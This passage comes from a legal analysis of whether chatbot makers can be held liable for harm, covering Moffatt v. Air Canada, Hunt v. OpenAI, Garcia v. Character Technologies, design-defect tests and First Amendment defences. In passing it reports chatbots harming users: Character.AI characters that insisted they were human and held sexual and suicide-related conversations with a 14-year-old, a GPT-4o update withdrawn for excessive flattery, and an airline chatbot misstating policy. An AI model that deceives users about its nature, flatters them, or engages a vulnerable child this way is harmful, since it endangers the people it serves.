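2. **A misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's actual policy.
3. **Carelessness.** Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.
5. **Loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

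Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website.

The airline also made mistakes one might expect from an amateur. It relied on contract terms without producing them. It offered no evidence of the reduced fare, so Rivers accepted the figure of about $380 each way that Moffatt had heard over the phone. With taxes and charges, Moffatt should have paid $979.48. Rivers awarded the $650.88 that Moffatt had paid beyond that, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

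No court has to follow this decision, since the tribunal is not a court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars that week, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem superficially, but expected many similar cases to follow. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as an incremental development from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today acknowledged that it was not a court decision but still used it to remind companies that they are responsible for their AI tools. Lawyers probably cite it so often because it came early, its facts are easy to follow, and there were few higher-level rulings to cite instead.

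Moffatt had a screenshot, a receipt and a seller to sue, and needed no expert. Someone who blames a model's developer for a psychiatric illness has none of those advantages. Our hypothetical claimant is also badly placed, because a $20,000 claim exceeds the limit in many small-claims courts and is too small for most lawyers to take on.

### Suing OpenAI alone

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI-safety campaigner in Hawaii, brought a test case asking a federal judge to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company put safety measures in place. He explained in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he was applying "well-established legal principles" to a new technology. His claims included design defect, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance.

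In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint that September for lack of standing. She found that Hunt's allegations concerned things AI "could" or "may" do to the state's jobs, culture and elections. None was a concrete injury to Hunt himself, and his expertise did not give him a personal stake. An order against OpenAI would also have left other companies' similar systems available in Hawaii. She did not decide whether ChatGPT is a defective product.

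Hunt cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that he read as giving standing to people with expertise and a long involvement in an issue. The judge answered that federal courts, where Hunt had chosen to file, apply a stricter test. Hunt could have avoided this part of the problem by filing in state court, where he could at least have argued that those decisions gave him standing.

The judge also did not read Hunt's filings leniently, because he is a lawyer. She let him try again on every claim except one, which relied on a doctrine that applies only to government bodies. Hunt filed a new complaint and another request for an injunction, and on 9 October she ordered OpenAI to respond, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025).

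Hebert says that ChatGPT injured him personally, so he avoids Hunt's problem. His 54-page complaint, filed in San Francisco on 6 May 2026, makes six claims, including strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. The specialist firms plead similar claims. Hebert filed his case as related to the coordinated ChatGPT litigation, and OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint when Tech Observer reported on it.

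### How one claimant's loss can hurt the next

Even a ruling that binds no other court can influence other judges. The judge in *Hunt* quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a California federal judge dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity and reminded the claimants that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". OpenAI can now cite both decisions against the next person who sues over future danger. Defendants can use a dismissal this way whoever drafted the complaint, but a claimant without legal training is more likely to bring a case that invites dismissal and less likely to know of decisions that point the other way.

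The risk is greater on appeal. If a self-represented claimant argues only that a chatbot gave dangerous answers and never identifies a safer design, an appeal court could hold that product law does not cover chatbots without having heard the argument that separates a product's design from its words. The parents in *Lemmon* won because their lawyers had drawn that kind of distinction. Galanter's repeat players would be glad to fight an appeal in which the claimant had not made that argument.

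A badly argued case does less damage to later claimants than it could, because American appeal courts decide most self-represented appeals in unpublished rulings that set no precedent, and later judges can decline to follow a decision in which nobody raised the important argument. The claimant is the most certain to suffer, because a final judgment on the merits normally prevents them from bringing the claim again with a lawyer.

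### Ways to get help

The cheapest help is limited-scope representation, in which a lawyer takes on only part of the case, such as drafting the complaint or answering the motion to dismiss. A lawyer hired for a few hours could have warned Hunt about federal standing. This kind of representation would do less for Hebert, who needs evidence more than help with drafting.

People generally have no right to a free lawyer in an American civil case. A federal judge can ask a lawyer to represent someone who cannot afford one, but usually does so only in exceptional circumstances and cannot force the lawyer to accept. By the time a claim looks promising enough for a judge to ask, the claimant may already have chosen the wrong court or left out the best legal theory.

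University law clinics do not depend on fees, so they could take cases that would not pay enough for a private lawyer. But they have few staff and are drawn to the same serious cases as other lawyers. For example, the Tech Accountability & Competition Project at Yale Law School is one of several groups representing a family in a lawsuit over a fatal overdose, which Bloomberg Law covered in *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

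An advocacy group can instead file a supporting brief (an amicus brief) in someone else's case. On appeal, the brief may give the judges an argument that the claimant missed. It cannot add facts that the claimant failed to plead or prove, and judges are often unwilling to decide a point that neither party raised.

Joining a group case is probably the most useful option for someone like Hebert. If 50 claimants shared the $100,000 of expert work in the invented example, each would pay $2,000, which is no more than the lawyer's expected fee. The lead lawyers would also argue the common questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, but each claimant would still have to prove their own injury.

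Coordination delays claims and takes some control away from claimants. When seven sets of claimants asked the California courts to coordinate the ChatGPT cases, OpenAI supported them. The Raines, who had sued more than two months before the others, opposed the request, as did First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 cases, including those two, and paused all of them until a new judge took over. A family with its own lawyers and a strong case had reason to object, but a claimant whom no firm would represent has much less to lose by waiting.

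## Pleading that the model is a product

Hebert and the claimants in the coordinated ChatGPT cases all plead strict product liability, so they need a court to accept that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's filings in the coordinated cases describe it as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

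If ChatGPT is a product, strict liability would spare the claimants from having to prove carelessness. That would most help a claimant who cannot show what went wrong inside the company. If ChatGPT is a service, they will have to rely mainly on negligence, which can be enough. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) points out that in October 2023 Judge Kuhl ruled that social media platforms "are not 'products' for purposes of product liability claims" but let negligence claims continue. K.G.M. later won on negligence.

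### Charts, mushrooms and software

In November 1964 an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. The airline used approach charts from Jeppesen, a company that turned government flight data into diagrams. The Las Vegas chart had one diagram showing 15 miles of the approach from above and another showing three miles from the side, but the two seemed to have the same scale. In *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981), the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding that the chart was a defective product, although its words and figures were correct.

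Ten years later, in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the same court reached the opposite result about a book. Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants after eating them. The judges held that product liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. They compared Jeppesen's chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. They feared that strict liability for ideas would deter authors from writing. They also rejected a negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts. But they remarked in passing that software might be a product if it fails to work as designed.

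A chatbot resembles both a book and a tool. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a mushroom is safe to eat gets text that may be wrong, as the readers in *Winter* did. But Putnam sold every reader the same book and had no way to know what any of them did with it. ChatGPT composes its reply for one user and can take into account what that user has already typed. This makes it look more like a tool, and it gives OpenAI an opportunity that no publisher has to prevent harm.

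Courts that have to decide whether something new is a product often turn to section 19 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability*. It defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar. Services do not count, even commercial ones.

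OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is a service because it runs on OpenAI's own computers, many users pay for it monthly, and it changes without their buying anything new. The example of electricity weakens that argument, because customers also pay for it monthly and receive it over a network from somebody else's plant. The claimants can add that OpenAI offers the same system to millions of strangers on standard terms, as a manufacturer does, whereas an accountant or a doctor does separate work for each client.

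Courts have often been unwilling to treat software as a product. According to McWaters and Stubblefield, for decades they treated it as a service and decided disputes mainly under the contract the user had accepted. *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned a statistical model that New Jersey judges consulted when deciding whom to release before trial. A man released under that system allegedly murdered the claimant's son. The Third Circuit held that the model was not a product, partly because it supplied only information and recommendations. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a California trial judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" but did not decide whether its recommendation software might be a product.

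In the federal social media cases in November 2023, Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked whether each feature that the claimants criticised resembled a tangible product or ideas and content, rather than classifying each platform as a whole. On this approach, an app can be a product for a claim about its parental controls but not for a claim about a post.

### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the first ruling to apply these ideas to a chatbot, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She was ruling on motions to dismiss, so the facts that follow are Megan Garcia's allegations.

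Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, then rated for ages 12 and over, lets users talk to "Characters", chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities or members of a profession. Characters stammered, appeared to type, and often insisted that they were real people. Sewell spoke mostly to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. According to his mother, he became addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family, left the school basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app attributed his problems to social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the Characters.

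The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida had adopted section 402A, the 1965 rule on strict liability, which does not define "product". Its official commentary gives only tangible examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. Conway therefore looked at other courts' decisions, several of which favoured the defendants. Judges had refused to treat the content of video games or of *Dungeons and Dragons* books as a product, even when families blamed that content for a killing.

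Conway's best authority for treating an app as a product was *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). A man hit by a Lyft driver had sued over the design of the Lyft app, alleging that it distracted the driver. A Florida trial judge held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not ideas expressed in it. That decision did not bind Conway. Nor did a federal magistrate judge's recommendation in a case against Grindr, which she also quoted. She noted that the parties had ended that case before anyone adopted the recommendation.

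Conway then sorted Garcia's complaints into two groups.

| About content | About design |
|---|---|
| Sexual conversations with Characters | No check of users' ages |
| Characters' remarks about suicide | No way to report a problem |
| | Characters programmed with human mannerisms |
| | No way for users to exclude indecent content |

She accepted that conversations with Characters may have ultimately harmed Sewell, but reasoned that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but did not extend that holding to claims that arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". In the same order she declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

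Some accounts overstate Conway's ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes her as treating the company's large language model "as a product rather than a service". She treated the app as a product, and only for some of the claims about it. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes this limit accurately, but its headline omits it. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) describes the ruling correctly. The case settled, so nobody proved that the app was defective.

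The underlying model mattered to the claim against Google. A company that supplies a part can be strictly liable if the part is defective, or if the company plays a substantial role in integrating the part into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google's engineers first built the model at the company, and that Google later supplied computing services the app could not have existed without. Conway found these allegations sufficient.

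The ruling seems narrower than the law professor Eric Goldman suggested. He thought it might make any developer that licenses a model strictly liable for whatever its customers build, and warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that developers would respond by keeping their models to themselves. Conway wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. A developer that sells ordinary access to a general-purpose model could argue that it had no special role in the customer's design.

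Goldman's other objection is harder to answer. He called the line between defects in the app and ideas in the app "illusory", since nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. Conway's reasoning is open to this criticism. Every conversation on Character.AI depends on the app's design, so her argument could turn almost any complaint about words into one about design. The Second Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Herrick*, although under Section 230. The filter for indecent content is a particularly awkward item on her list, because it works by classifying the words themselves.

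The distinction still works for some features. An age check operates before a conversation begins, and a reporting button does the same thing whatever the user reports. Goldman argued that the First Amendment forbids courts from requiring age checks, but his argument is weaker now because, a month after *Garcia*, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on many pornographic websites.

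### Rulings since *Garcia*

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided again whether a chatbot is a product. Defence lawyers writing in Law360 in January found that courts had not adopted a general theory of defect or duty for AI, and the cases since then have mostly concerned procedure.

In February 2026, Judge Murphy of the Superior Court of California coordinated the San Francisco litigation under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. McWaters and Stubblefield cite that title as evidence that courts are willing to embrace the claimants' theory, but it proves very little because the judge did not rule on the claims in that order.

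The lawyers in those cases told the court in July that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) expected the litigation to last for years. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) on 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

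In April, a federal judge let *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* proceed without saying how he would answer its product liability question. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, is suing OpenAI in the case. OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss or pause it because Adams's estate was already suing in state court, as Courthouse News reported. Judge Richard Seeborg refused because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He also observed that federal courts often handle product liability questions about new technology. The estate's lawyers, Hagens Berman, headed their account of the ruling "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which can mislead readers into thinking he ruled on the product liability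 question.

Several other cases could produce the next ruling. In a wrongful-death suit over Gemini, Google argued in May that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character Technologies partly under product liability law, calling its app a "defective and unreasonably dangerous product", as quoted in Law360's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit over chatbot safety*. California's appeal courts could also decide the question for social media first. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* urges them to treat platform features as products, continuing the modernisation of consumer protection that the state's courts began a century ago.

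### Two tests for a defective design

A claimant who establishes that the model is a product must still prove that its design was defective. California's supreme court set out two ways to prove a design defect in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a loader that injured its operator.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. Adam Raine's parents rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Jurors would have to decide whether an ordinary user expects a chatbot to carry on as before when a teenager writes about suicide, and they might well answer no without hearing from an engineer.

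Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. In California, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This helps anyone suing an AI company, because the company has nearly all the data.

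The test for a design defect depends on the state. California limits the consumer-expectations test to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI could argue that people do not learn from using a chatbot how reliably software can recognise a crisis. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), an asbestos case, Florida's supreme court kept the consumer-expectations test and refused to make claimants prove a reasonable alternative design. States that follow the newer Restatement require that proof.

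### Weighing a safeguard

A safeguard for dangerous conversations is the most obvious alternative design. In an example with invented figures, a chatbot's 20 million users hold 1.2 billion conversations a year, and 100 of these users suffer serious harm because of what the chatbot writes. Each serious harm counts as a loss of $10 million. The company could add software that detects danger and either redirects the conversation, by dropping any role-play and offering a crisis line, or ends it and locks the account for a day. Either version wrongly interrupts one conversation in a thousand.

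| Per year | Redirect | End |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms prevented | 40 | 50 |
| Conversations wrongly interrupted | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Cost to users of wrong interruptions | $2.4 million ($2 each) | $24 million ($20 each) |
| Serious harms caused by wrong interruptions | 2 | 20 |
| Cost to build and run | $10 million | $10 million |
| Net harms prevented | 38 | 30 |
| Net benefit | $367.6 million | $266 million |

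On these figures, a chatbot with neither safeguard fails the risk-utility test by a wide margin. Redirecting costs $12.4 million a year, so it would be worthwhile even if the serious harms it prevented outnumbered those it caused by only two. The company would gain little by objecting to the price of the software or the annoyance to users.

The defendant would do better to argue that interruptions are dangerous. Some of the people the software wrongly cuts off will be distressed users who were getting useful support. In the example, ending the conversation seriously harms one in 60,000 of those it wrongly interrupts. If the true figure were one in 24,000, ending the conversation would cause as many harms as it prevented. A claimant's lawyer should therefore choose carefully which alternative to plead, because ending the conversation sounds safer and prevents more of the original harms, but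 redirecting it is better overall and easier to defend.

On the same figures, redirecting would have prevented 40 of the 100 harms. Without further evidence, the chance that it would have saved any particular victim is therefore 40%, which is too low to meet the civil standard of proof. Even if the design was plainly defective, an individual claimant could lose unless the chat logs or other evidence show that this user would probably have responded to the safeguard.

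### Naming the defect in a trained model

Defendants can also argue that a trained model has no identifiable part to call defective. An engineer can find the faulty line in ordinary software, but a model's replies come from billions of numbers that training adjusted together. The National Law Review article quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why such a system makes the choices it does. The article suggests this could make the usual analysis of defects and alternative designs difficult to apply.

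The argument confuses proving a design defect with explaining the product's internal mechanism. A design claim requires evidence that the product was too dangerous and, in many states, that the company could have made it safer, but it does not require an account of the mechanism. A car that rolls over too easily has a defective design even if none of its parts is faulty.

AI companies also change their models' behaviour without knowing what each parameter does. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. It later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed. A claimant could use this to show that excessive flattery is a fault the company can recognise, trace to a decision and correct.

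Much of what claimants complain about is outside the model anyway.

| What the claimant criticises | Possible alternative | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that carries intimate details from one conversation to the next | Turn it off for children, or after signs of a crisis | Most users find it useful |
| No age check | Check age before allowing companion features | Irrelevant if the victim was an adult |
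| Flattering or human-like tone | Train the model to agree less and to say that it is software | Very close to a complaint about the words |
| Rushed release testing | Test long conversations before launch | Concerns the company's conduct |

Release testing is a poor fit for a strict liability claim because the claim depends on whether the product is defective, and a chatbot can be defective or safe regardless of how well it was tested. Evidence that a company cut its tests short is more useful for proving negligence, or for showing that the company could have found the problem. This is a good reason to plead both strict liability and negligence.

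Pleading that a model is a product can also let plaintiffs use a defendant's later safety improvements as evidence. American courts usually exclude evidence that a defendant made its product safer after an accident, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make such changes. But California's supreme court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, a California jury could therefore hear about parental controls that OpenAI added after a claimant's injury, as evidence that the earlier design was defective.

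### Software as a product in European law

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American judges are still debating. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 product liability directive, expressly defines software as a product. According to its preamble, software includes AI systems, whether the user installs them or accesses them online as a service. A company could not avoid the directive by calling its chatbot a "software-based service". The directive treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a business.

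The claimant must be a natural person and can recover for death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". That last category could help someone in Hebert's position. The test for a defect resembles California's consumer-expectations test. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The directive also makes evidence easier to obtain and use.

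Under the directive's preamble, pure information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the content of media files or e-books, for example. The EU's Court of Justice had already made that distinction in *VI v. Krone* (2021), a European counterpart to *Winter*. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

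A company will probably cite *Krone* if a claimant blames a chatbot's advice. The exclusion is better read as protecting content that software merely stores or displays. An AI system's whole function is to produce output, and it would make little sense to include AI systems by name and then exclude the main way a chatbot can cause harm. But the exclusion does not mention generated text, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the point.

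The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive, which never mentioned software, continues to govern older products. Model developers release updates often, so lawyers will argue about when a chatbot became a new product. The preamble to the new rules supports treating a substantial update as a new release.

Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. Germany's federal cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a state is late, its courts cannot apply the directive directly against a private company, though they must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Claimants choosing between European courts therefore need to check the national statute as well as the directive.

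### Reform in Britain and the American Law Institute

The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still defines a product as "any goods or electricity". It is unclear whether this includes software supplied without a physical object. In *St Albans City and District Council v. International Computers Ltd* (1996), a case about the sale of goods, Sir Iain Glidewell said in the Court of Appeal that a disk containing a program is goods but the program alone is not. On that approach, a chatbot in a browser would fall outside the 1987 Act, and an injured user would have to prove negligence. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took on a review of product liability that includes digital products and AI. Its recommendations will change the law only if Parliament acts on them.

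The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, led by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. It will produce "Principles", which recommend what the law should be, whereas a Restatement mainly summarises rules that courts already apply. The Principles may therefore carry less weight with a cautious judge, although Prosser's section 402A also went well beyond what most courts had decided and still spread to most states. The institute's projects usually take several years, so many of the pending cases could reach a ruling first.

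## Answering the defence that the output is protected speech

A claimant who persuades a judge that a chatbot is a product still has to answer a First Amendment defence, because products such as books, records and video games can also be protected speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that games, like books and films, communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and that they also do so through the player's interaction with a virtual world.

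*Brown* was about a statute. The main authority for applying the First Amendment to damages is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over factual errors in a newspaper advertisement. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) applies that case to chatbots. Tone, who works for the free-speech group FIRE (the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression), expects developers who face broad liability to stop their chatbots from discussing whole subjects, because they cannot check every answer before a user reads it.

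An AI company can argue that the output is the company's own expression, that users have a right to receive the output whoever wrote it, or that the design of the app is expressive. A claimant needs an answer to each argument, because defeating one does not defeat the others.

### Songs, games and television

For decades American judges have rejected most claims that a song, a game or a broadcast led someone to violence or suicide. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a federal judge in Florida refused to hold a broadcaster liable for a boy's alleged addiction to violent television. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, saying that liability would limit artists to "only the broadest standard of taste and acceptance".

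*Watters v. TSR* (6th Cir. 1990) is the closest of these cases to *Garcia*. Sheila Watters said her son died by suicide after becoming so absorbed in *Dungeons & Dragons* that he could no longer separate its fantasies from reality. The judges feared that the only way to keep the game from every "mentally fragile" person would be to stop selling it. More recently, a family sued Netflix over a series about a teenager's suicide. To avoid the earlier cases, they blamed the software that had allegedly steered vulnerable children towards the series. The judge rejected that argument because "[w]ithout the content, there would be no claim."

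The courts in these cases were concerned that liability might make authors avoid risky subjects, and that authors cannot know which stranger will react badly. The first concern also applies to chatbots, since people ask them about medicines, chemicals and the law. The second is weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot may be replying to someone who has just described a crisis to it. Humans also wrote the lyrics and scripts in those cases, so nobody had to ask whether the works were speech.

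### What the judge decided about speech in *Garcia*

Judge Conway considered this defence in May 2025. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive, and that this barred every claim. The plaintiff, Garcia, replied that the company could not rely on its users' rights, and that the output was not speech anyway.

Conway rejected Garcia's argument that the company could not assert its users' rights. A party normally cannot assert someone else's rights, but courts often make an exception for sellers whose customers would lose access to something. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21.

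The company then had to show that the output was speech, but Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind most chatbots.) The company had compared its Characters to computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media. Conway wanted to know how the Characters resembled them in the ways that had mattered to the Supreme Court in *Brown* and in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case on platforms' moderation of posts. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

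She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett accepted that software carries out a human choice when a platform's staff write it to remove posts with a particular message. She was less sure about software that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, or an AI tool that itself determines which posts are hateful. Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the First Amendment implications "might be different" in those cases.

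People on both sides have overstated the ruling. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, summarised it as if it had held that the outputs were unprotected because they lack human intention. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) treated it as denying AI output any First Amendment protection. *The Listener’s First Amendment* more accurately attributes Conway's refusal to the stage the case had reached. The company could have raised the defence again once there was evidence, but the parties settled.

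FIRE wanted an immediate appeal because first rulings on a new technology tend to last. Its example was *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first federal appeal ruling on Section 230. Hundreds of courts later adopted that ruling's broad reading of the statute. Conway refused the early appeal, so her order lacks the authority of an appeal court's ruling.

### The output as the developer's expression

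FIRE mainly argued that a model's output is its developers' expression, because they choose the training material, reward some answers and discourage others. The defendants had not made this argument. FIRE's best Supreme Court authority is *Hurley* (1995), which held that the organisers of a Boston parade expressed themselves by choosing who could march, even though the marchers brought their own messages. FIRE also relied on *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), in which a federal judge in Illinois applied the First Amendment to video-game algorithms. The judge reasoned that people had developed the algorithms, which "generated words and images its human creators intended".

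Intention is the difficulty. A game designer writes the lines, or at least the rules that produce them. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when a general-purpose model answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. His argument rules out the possible speakers one at a time:

1. The model has no constitutional rights.
2. Its developers built it to answer almost anything, including questions on subjects they know nothing about, and they cannot predict a particular answer. Salib compares them to parents, who teach a child to talk but do not speak through the child.
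3. The user asked because they wanted something other than their own thoughts.
4. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so if none of them is speaking, the company is not speaking either.

Garcia's lawyers similarly accused the company of trying to stretch the First Amendment beyond "expressions of human volition", according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, supported them by drawing a comparison to copyright law, which does not protect content that no human created. Nobody in *Garcia* claimed that chatbots enjoy any of the free speech rights of people, but some coverage, such as Bomboy's (2025) *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, blurred the issue by asking whether they do.

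Salib's comparison with parents understates how much control developers have. He accepts that they can adjust a model with human ratings, though only in general terms. But OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days, which no parent could do with a child. A court might reasonably distinguish a developer's policies from a model's individual outputs. A policy that the model will not write party propaganda looks like an editor's choice, but a particular sentence to a 14-year-old does not, because no employee chose or read it. Salib's view is also a minority one among the scholars he discusses, although they disagree about whether the speech belongs to the programmers or the users.

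If a company argues that a model's output is its own expression, a claimant can hold it responsible for those words. Claimants can also weaken their own position by describing the output as speech. In her complaint, Garcia blamed the defendants' words, "what they said to Sewell", and FIRE quoted the phrase as an admission that the output was expression. A claimant who denies that the output is speech should describe it as something the product did.

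### The user's right to receive the output

A company can avoid that drawback by relying on its audience's rights instead of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any. *Lamont* is probably the best authority for protecting text whose author has no constitutional rights.

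As Calvert (2025) points out in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, the court does not have to decide who is speaking under this argument. The company also remains free to deny in another case that it published anything, and Goldman suspects that this is why the defendants in *Garcia* preferred the argument.

Calvert thinks *Brown* should have been enough for Conway to treat the chatbot's output as speech. In *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, he argues that a chatbot character communicates ideas through dialogue just as a video game character does. He finds it odd to apply Barrett's doubts to newly written text in a case about readers' rights, because she was discussing how platforms sort other people's posts. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, the law professor Jane Bambauer argues that giving people what they want can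 still be expression. A studio may make a superhero film only because audiences will pay for it, and the film is still speech. She also asks whether Florida could ban ChatGPT from producing criticism of the state's governor.

The government surely could not restrict AI output to shield a governor from criticism, and any theory that leaves output wholly unprotected has trouble explaining why. Salib, however, would protect people's interest in reading AI output. He would let the government regulate the output for any "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason, but shielding a governor from criticism is not legitimate. The weakness of his test is its source, *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors wanted to hear a Marxist scholar whom the government would not let into the country. Judges defer to the government far more on immigration than on reading matter, so *Lamont* seems the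 closer precedent.

The right to receive speech is also a stronger defence in some lawsuits than in others. In *Garcia* the listener was a child who had allegedly become addicted to the app, and his mother was suing. Goldman has no doubt that the output was speech, but he was still "extremely uncomfortable" celebrating a right to receive it on those facts. The company was in effect defending other users' access to the app. That argument is stronger against an order to change the app for everyone than against damages for one family, although a large enough award could also force the company to change it.

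### Design as expression

Claimants who plead a design defect hope to keep content out of the case, as K.G.M.'s lawyers did against Meta and YouTube. Companies reply that design is expressive too. In *Angelilli*, the claimants said that the game makers could have fixed addictive features "without changing any content at all". The judge was not persuaded, and compared the argument to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers. Goldman also considers an app's design integral to its developer's expression.

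Other judges disagree, including Judge Kuhl in K.G.M.'s case. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused requests by Meta, TikTok and Google to block three provisions of a California law on children's social media. According to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected* (2026), he held that the ranking systems behind personalised feeds carry no expressive message of their own. This is close to what Barrett suggested in *Moody*, but it is a trial judge's ruling on a preliminary request. It also helps plaintiffs less in chatbot cases, because a chatbot writes sentences rather than ranking posts.

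Even Bambauer thought Conway was right to limit the product claims to features such as age checks, because that avoided the usual First Amendment defence. Claims about the human mannerisms on Conway's list of alleged design defects are more vulnerable to that defence. A Character's stammer may keep a lonely teenager talking, but novelists also use stammers to show that somebody is nervous. A claimant who has to choose between the two kinds of claim should therefore lead with the one about age checks.

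### Incitement and instructions for crime

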